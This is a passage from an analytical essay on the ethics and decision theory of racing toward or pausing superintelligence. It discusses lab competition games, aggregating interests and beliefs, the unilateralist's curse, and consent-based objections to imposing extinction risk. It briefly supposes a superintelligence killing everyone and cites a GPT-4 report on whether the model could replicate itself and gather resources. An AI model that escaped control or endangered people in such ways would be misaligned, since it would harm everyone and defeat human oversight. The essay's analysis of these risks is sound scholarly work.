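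*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the comparisons Alexander used to answer Vitalik. For example, someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still not want one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs. Pace suggests a different comparison, in which citizens raise a militia to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promise to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia.

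Unlike nuclear weapons, which can deter a country's enemies without being used, a careful company's superintelligence protects nobody until the company deploys it, and then it might kill everyone. Alexander's case therefore depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. If its risk were 38% instead of 20%, and theirs were still 40%, staying in the race would lower the overall risk by only one percentage point. Stopping for good would then be better if it had more than about a 3% chance of causing a general pause. Some of Alexander's critics treat not taking part as a moral constraint that holds whatever these numbers are.

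### Rivals who think alike

Carlsmith mentions another reason for dropping out, which is to follow the policy one hopes everyone in the same position would follow, even if one doesn't expect them to. This can be a moral ideal, as it is for Vitalik, and can also be part of a theory of rational choice.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. In the prisoner's dilemma with C at 1, one laboratory's choice does not change the other's, and racing is better whatever the other does, so the theory recommends that both race. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how things are likely to turn out given that the agent performs it. If two laboratories have similar staff, information and ways of reasoning, one laboratory's decision to pause is evidence that the other will pause too. If each puts the chance that the other will make the same choice, whichever that is, above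 about 70%, evidential theory recommends pausing.

Causal theorists object that this confuses evidence with influence. They argue that pausing won't change what the rival does, so a laboratory that pauses only gives up an advantage. Evidential theorists answer that two rivals who follow the evidential theory get 0.50 each, while two who follow the causal theory get 0.28 each.

In practice, the evidential argument requires rivals to be very similar. If a company would race 90% of the time whatever its competitor chose, the competitor's choice is no evidence of what the company will do, and both theories recommend that the competitor race. The argument also matters less as the catastrophe gets worse, because the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a causal theorist who thinks the rival will probably pause should pause too.

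### Adding up interests

Suppose all the rivals agreed to accept a joint decision. They would still need a way to combine many people's preferences into one. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that expected utility theory leaves little choice about the form this takes. He assumed that everyone obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences obey them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

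U = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and they can matter enormously for a moratorium. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose also that a tenth of the population is so old or ill that each has a 10% chance of dying in any year, while everyone else has a 0.5% chance. Under Bostrom's launch rule, the first group would want to launch immediately and the rest would want to wait about 16 years.

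If each person's expected years of life count equally, the group should wait about nine and a half years, by which time about 60% of the old and ill would be dead. If the expected years of the old and ill count double, the best wait is about three years, and if they count triple, the group should not wait at all. A majority vote would choose the 16-year wait that the healthy prefer. All these people have the same beliefs about AI, and each maximises their own expected years of life, so further research into the danger would not resolve their conflict.

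### Adding up beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. When people disagree about the probabilities, even an option they all prefer can be a bad choice. Suppose two states are considering a race that carries a 10% chance of extinction. For each state, extinction is worth 0, losing 0.2, a mutual pause 0.7, and winning 1. If each is 90% sure that it would win a race they both survived, each values the race at 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.83, so both prefer it to a pause.

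They cannot both be right. Whatever the true chance of winning is, the race's values to the two states add up to 1.08, compared with 1.4 for the pause, so at least one state would be better off pausing. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the choice only because they disagree about the facts. Spurious unanimity can also support a moratorium, since two governments might sign a treaty because each expected to cheat without getting caught.

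Trying to avoid the problem by combining beliefs and values separately can lead to a choice that everyone opposes. Suppose a government takes the probability of catastrophe from experts and h, the value of the halted world, from the public. The experts put the probability at 40% and h at 0.3, while the public puts them at 5% and 0.9. Both groups would proceed, because the experts value proceeding at 0.6 and a halt at 0.3, and the public values them at 0.95 and 0.9. But the government would combine the experts' 40% with the public's 0.9 and choose a halt, by 0.9 to 0.6. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that methods of this kind will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, except in special cases such as letting one person decide everything.

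That may be the right result here. If the public accepted the experts' estimate, it would want a halt, and its earlier support for proceeding depended on a belief that the government has reason to reject. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler therefore proposed in 2004 that a group need respect unanimity only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the two states in the race get equal weight, each has a 50% chance of winning. The race is then worth 0.54 to each, and they should pause. But somebody still has to choose whose estimates to include and how much weight to give each one, and the experts' estimates range from under 1% to about 50%.

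Groups that never combine their beliefs face a different danger, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several people can do something that affects them all. Suppose five laboratories could each release a system whose true value to the world is −1. Each makes an independent estimate with a typical error of 1 and releases the system if its estimate is positive. Any one laboratory has a 16% chance of making that mistake, but the chance that at least one does is 58% with five laboratories and 82% with ten. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic laboratory's estimate determines whether the system is released.

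If the five released the system only when a majority had positive estimates, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 3%. Real laboratories share evidence and can make the same mistakes, so both the curse and the benefit of voting would be smaller. The curse can also work against research. If any one government could stop frontier AI everywhere, for instance by destroying chip factories, the most pessimistic government would decide, and it might stop a technology worth having.

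Tan also applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to companies that race because they consider themselves safer. The two problems can occur together, but the original curse requires only that the agents' estimates differ, not that any of them think they are better than the others.

This analysis still uses expected utility theory. The payoffs in the games are utilities, and each player chooses the act with the highest expected utility given what it thinks the others will do. The theory does not supply those beliefs, or the weights a group would need to act as one agent. A single government ruling both states in the first table would choose a mutual pause at every value of C shown there. Two governments with the same utilities would race if C were 1, without either miscalculating.

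## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

Even if a world government had agreed probabilities and utilities, people could still object that nobody had given it permission to gamble. A supporter of a moratorium could accept that proceeding has the higher expected utility and still think it wrong, because the lives at stake belong to other people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Geudens (2026) in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*.

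### The argument from consent

The argument has three premises:

1. Companies that develop frontier AI expose everyone to a risk of death.
2. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, and expected benefits do not by themselves make it right.

If all three are true, the companies should stop until they have people's agreement or have made the risk very small.

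Earlier sections dealt with the first premise, and the second is hard to deny. Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have seen the problem. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes him as saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Someone who uses a chatbot has hardly agreed to the risks of its successors, and about two billion of the people at risk are children.

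The third premise is the controversial one. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, supports it with a story about a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open and asks the passengers whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with Altman's decision about whether to release GPT-5. With AI, nobody knows the probability, the stakes and the benefits are both far greater, and nobody has asked the people at risk. He thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The difference in stakes seems to count at least partly the other way, because each person at risk has one life to lose in either case but could gain much more from AI than five minutes.

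The story also doesn't separate consent from expected utility. Five minutes is about one four-millionth of the 40 years that an average passenger has left, so an expected utility maximiser would refuse the jump too. A better test is a passenger who is having a heart attack and has a 10% chance of dying unless she reaches hospital at once. Jumping is clearly better for her. But if she is awake and says no, most people would think the driver should wait, just as a surgeon should not operate on a competent patient who refuses. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery doesn't separate the two either, because his patient gets to choose.

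Consent matters even more when the benefits go to someone else. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) charges that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Whether or not he is right about their motives, a calculation that counts enough happy future minds can favour taking that risk even if every living person opposes it.

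Mowshowitz goes further than Häggström and calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, and allows that someone might have a very good reason to continue. The claim is therefore best understood as putting the burden of proof on the developer, a weaker position than absolute prohibition.

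### Two bomb tests

People have risked everyone's lives before without asking for consent. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which called the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself, and added that the risks needed further research. The nuclear test and the release of GPT-4 both went ahead.

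The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists, because the report Häggström quotes is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so the decision-makers could not have read that sentence beforehand. His main point still holds, because they knew about the worry and chose for everyone. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but they did not know that then, and a good result does not show that they were entitled to take the chance.

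Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and seriously irradiated more than a thousand. The victims included Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to the risk. Castle Bravo is better evidence than Trinity that experts can badly underestimate a danger they have studied, though we cannot infer from either test how likely an AI catastrophe is.

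### Whose agreement would be enough

In medicine, consent means that the patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this idea can be extended to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and the technical progress that has made people richer would stop. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

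Häggström asks instead for the collective consent of a well-informed public, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. Saunders, who has proposed principles for the race to AGI, asks only that people without a conflict of interest take part in the decision. Either would improve on a choice by a few executives, but neither gives each person at risk the choice the heart patient had. A majority can vote to expose a minority to a risk the minority rejects, and an American election would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

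Hansson has suggested another standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking, but pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most drive or ride in cars themselves. To meet this standard, AI companies would need a credible way to share the gains with everyone. They would also have to show that the gamble is good for each person, which depends on that person's age, health and prospects.

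### Everyone at 97%, or 97% for certain

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence lengthens the average life if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. One critic responded with a different launch, which is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 more years. That launch and one with a 97% chance of killing everyone both give an average of 42 more years, compared with 40 for a halt, so the model ranks them equally and places both above halting.

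The critic thinks almost everybody would find it horrible to kill 97% of humanity for certain. But the critic argues that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider this better than the gamble, since about 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. The critic concludes that the gamble must be horrible too. The critic also tries to answer objections about fairness and grief by suggesting that the survivors could be chosen by lot, so that everyone has the same chance, and in clusters, so that families and friends live or die together.

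Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, and that such an increase does not make the risk acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are parallel. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians object to.

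The appeal to equal results is weak. If 97% of people had already died, killing the rest would make everyone equal, but nobody would call that an improvement. Equal chances don't favour the gamble either, although fairness can conflict with avoiding catastrophe, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose either one named person out of two will certainly die, or each will face an independent 50% risk. The second arrangement is fairer and has the same expected number of deaths, but it brings a 25% chance that both die. A lottery to choose which one dies would give them equal chances without the risk of losing both. The critic's lottery also avoids the conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe.

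Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance may help defend a government that merely permits research, but it is less convincing as a defence of the company that launches the system. Launching it is more like planting a bomb, which is hard to defend even if the bomb has a 3% chance of being a dud.

The critic's argument shows that the average number of years cannot be all that matters, but not that every such gamble is wrong. A vaccine that saves many lives but kills one recipient in a million will kill about a thousand people if a billion receive it, and governments reasonably approve vaccines like that. So people who share the critic's horror at 97% still need to say at what percentage the gamble becomes unacceptable.

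### How small a risk is small enough

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a deontologist can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy, because building it merely raises the possibility that people will die, as driving does. A constraint against imposing any risk would forbid crossing the street, which, as Häggström notes, has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Häggström would not object to releasing a model with a one-in-10^30 chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that very seriously but does not declare the risk forbidden.

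The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, which is the same as the break-even probability. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not state his own figure, but says it is far below the existing risk, which he puts at 10% or more. The name "Faust parameter" is a little misleading, because Faust pledged only his own soul, whereas a risk of extinction falls on everyone.

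Frank Jackson and Michael Smith explained the trouble with a fixed threshold in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is legitimate defence if he means to kill them, but an absolutist says that nobody may kill him if he is innocent, however many people it would save. If the absolutist permits shooting when the chance of innocence is below 5%, and there is a 4% chance that this skier is innocent, then shooting him is allowed.

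If a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent, the absolutist permits shooting him too. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 7.8%, so the absolutist forbids shooting both.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that this adds up risks borne by different people. A constraint protects individuals, and the first skier's chance of being innocent is 4% whatever happens to the second. This is a good answer for skiers but does not help AI developers, because every new model endangers the same eight billion people. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for each of its successors and competitors. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be just over one half.

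The limit could instead apply to the total risk that each person faces from AI. To keep the total for 35 releases below 2%, each release could carry a risk of about one in 1,700. But companies would have to share this allowance, and whoever released a dangerous model first could use up everyone else's share. A company also could not tell whether its next release was permissible without knowing what its competitors had released.

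TFD, in *deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a constraint of this kind applies only to people who themselves believe that their work is likely to cause great harm. On this view, an engineer who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion may be mistaken but has not broken the rule. This is too lenient unless people also have a duty to form their beliefs carefully, since someone who fires a gun at another person without checking whether it is loaded is not excused by having thought it was empty.

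Alexander raises a similar difficulty in *What Deontological Bars?*, which asks whether a moral constraint forbids people to help even the most responsible AI companies. He considers the rule that nobody should do what would be bad if everyone did it, with an exception when others have already abandoned the norm and would defeat anyone who kept it. So many people already work for AI companies that the exception seems to apply. But he wonders how large the loss from keeping a norm must be before someone may break it, and questions whether he believes that an act becomes permissible at some exact number. He also notes that the exception would let someone become a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than whoever would otherwise do the job.

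### Complaints before and after the fact

Contractualists try to do without a fixed threshold. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test this by comparing the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option. Ex ante contractualists judge complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the result, while ex post contractualists judge them by what actually happens to people.

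In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Judged ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, the second vaccine is plausibly better for every child, so none has a complaint against it. The ex post view looks at outcomes instead. About a thousand children will die, and each has a stronger complaint against the second vaccine than a child with a paralysed leg would have against the first. Frick defends the ex ante view because the ex post view would forbid many ordinary activities that are certain to kill somebody eventually.

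Neither ex ante nor ex post contractualism supports the ranking on which the 97% objection depends. Ex ante, each person has a 3% chance of survival under both deals, so their complaints are equal. Ex post, the deal in which 97% of people die is certain to have victims, while the gamble has only a 97% chance of having any. A contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone will have them should therefore slightly prefer the gamble. The loss of humanity's future does not count in this comparison because it is not any one person's complaint.

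Frick adds a condition that would rule out the critic's lottery. If a policy has several steps, each step must be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. A lottery that picks children for lethal medical experiments might improve every child's prospects before the draw, but nobody could justify the experiment to the child who was picked. The critic's lottery fails in the same way once the names are drawn. A launch that endangers everyone at once avoids this objection because it never singles anyone out.

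Contractualism may also be less favourable to a moratorium than supporters of the consent argument would expect. Suppose successful AI would leave everyone with 75 years to live, and that a launch carries a 30% risk of killing everybody. Everyone can then expect 52.5 more years after a launch. A young person who would otherwise live for 60 more years has a complaint of 7.5 years against proceeding, while an old person with five years left has a much stronger complaint of 47.5 years against halting. The old person's complaint is also stronger ex post, ignoring the probabilities, because they would lose 70 years from a halt that turned out to be needless, while the young person would lose 60 in a catastrophe.

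One answer is that the young person would be worse off overall, because they would have lived so briefly. Another is that the two complaints differ in kind, because the company would kill the young person, while the old person would die of disease.

### The people a halt leaves to die

The people who would die during a moratorium have not agreed to it, just as the rest of humanity has not agreed to superintelligence. If every option that might lead to someone's death required that person's consent, both halting and proceeding would be wrong. A supporter of the consent argument therefore has to hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people believe something like this, for example that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out.

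The distinction supports the case for a halt when a company stops its own research. The company is like a lifeguard who stays on the beach, and its duty to rescue people is limited if the rescue would endanger others.

Unlike a company that halts its own research, a government that imposes a moratorium stops other people from attempting the rescue. Someone who holds back a willing lifeguard does more than allow the swimmer to drown. But a government that lets research continue only allows companies to endanger people. So the distinction between doing and allowing, applied mechanically, favours halting when a company makes the choice and proceeding when a government does.

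The government can answer that it may hold back a lifeguard whose speedboat would probably run over other swimmers. If the companies have no right to take the risk, stopping them does not wrong the people they hoped to save. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the risk is impermissible, which the consent argument was meant to establish. The answer also becomes weaker as the risk falls. If the chance of hitting a swimmer were one in a billion, the government could not use that danger to justify holding the lifeguard back.

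A less rigid version of the constraint gives more weight to harm that people do than to harm they allow, and this weight can be entered into an ordinary calculation. Suppose each death that a decider causes counts ten times as much as one they fail to prevent. On the person-affecting view, reducing risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 13 years of delay, up from about 16 months without the extra weight.

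### Putting the constraint into the utilities

Philosophers call this move consequentialising. Its defenders, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, hold that a theory that ranks outcomes can reproduce most moral views if the description of each outcome includes what the agent did. "Everyone dies" and "everyone dies because of me" are then different outcomes, and the second can have a lower utility. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

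In the small decision table, let c be the extra badness of having caused the catastrophe oneself, so that its utility falls from 0 to −c. The break-even probability becomes

(1 − h) / (1 + c).

A decision-maker who sets h, the value of the halted world, at 0.5 and faces a 20% risk should halt if c is above 1.5. The acceptable risk shrinks as c grows, but it reaches zero only if c is infinite, which brings back the problems of infinitely bad outcomes.

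But this penalty applies only if the catastrophe happens, while the consent argument also covers gambles that turn out well. A driver who jumps the bridge against the passengers' wishes has wronged them even if the taxi lands safely. To represent that, the decider has to subtract a penalty from the utility of success too. If the penalty is fixed, it counts as heavily against a one-in-a-trillion risk as against a 20% risk, which is absurd. If it grows with the risk, the utility of an outcome depends on its probability, which expected utility theory does not allow.

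The decider could describe the outcome as "success after a 20% risk". But the axioms require preferences about every possible gamble, including one that leads to this outcome for certain, and it is hard to say what "success after a 20% risk" would mean if there had been no risk. Critics also call a theory that allows such descriptions empty, the same objection they raise when the Allais choices are explained away by describing an outcome as "$0 and regret". Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) argues that some moral views do not fit the theory even when outcomes are redescribed. For instance, a theory that always permits the best available option cannot represent a dilemma in which every option is wrong. A strict consent requirement would create such a dilemma if it applied to both halting and proceeding.

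The charge of emptiness is fair only if the decider adjusts the penalties after each choice. Someone who sets c at 1.5 and keeps it there must apply it to other proposals too. For a pause that they value at 0.9, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 4%, so they cannot consistently proceed when the probability is 8%. The theory therefore constrains their choices, although it does not explain why causing a death is worse than allowing one.

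Fixed penalties can also change whether a careful company should stay in the race. In the earlier example, the overall risk is 30% if the company stays and 40% if it stops for good and nobody follows. If it stays, 10 of the 30 percentage points come from its own system and 20 from its rival's. Suppose the company counts a catastrophe it causes k times as heavily as one it fails to prevent. The weighted risk is then 10k + 20 if it stays and 40 if it stops, so it should stop if k is above 2.

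Alexander would probably think that is a mistake. Pace quotes him as saying that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or its arms makers to stop supplying it, merely because war is evil. Pace responds with the example of a country that stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before another country does the same. This is closer to the AI race, because the country's plan endangers the people it is supposed to protect. Even so, on the figures in the example of the careful company, the people at risk would be safer if the company stayed. They could release it from the constraint for that reason, but only if someone asked them first.
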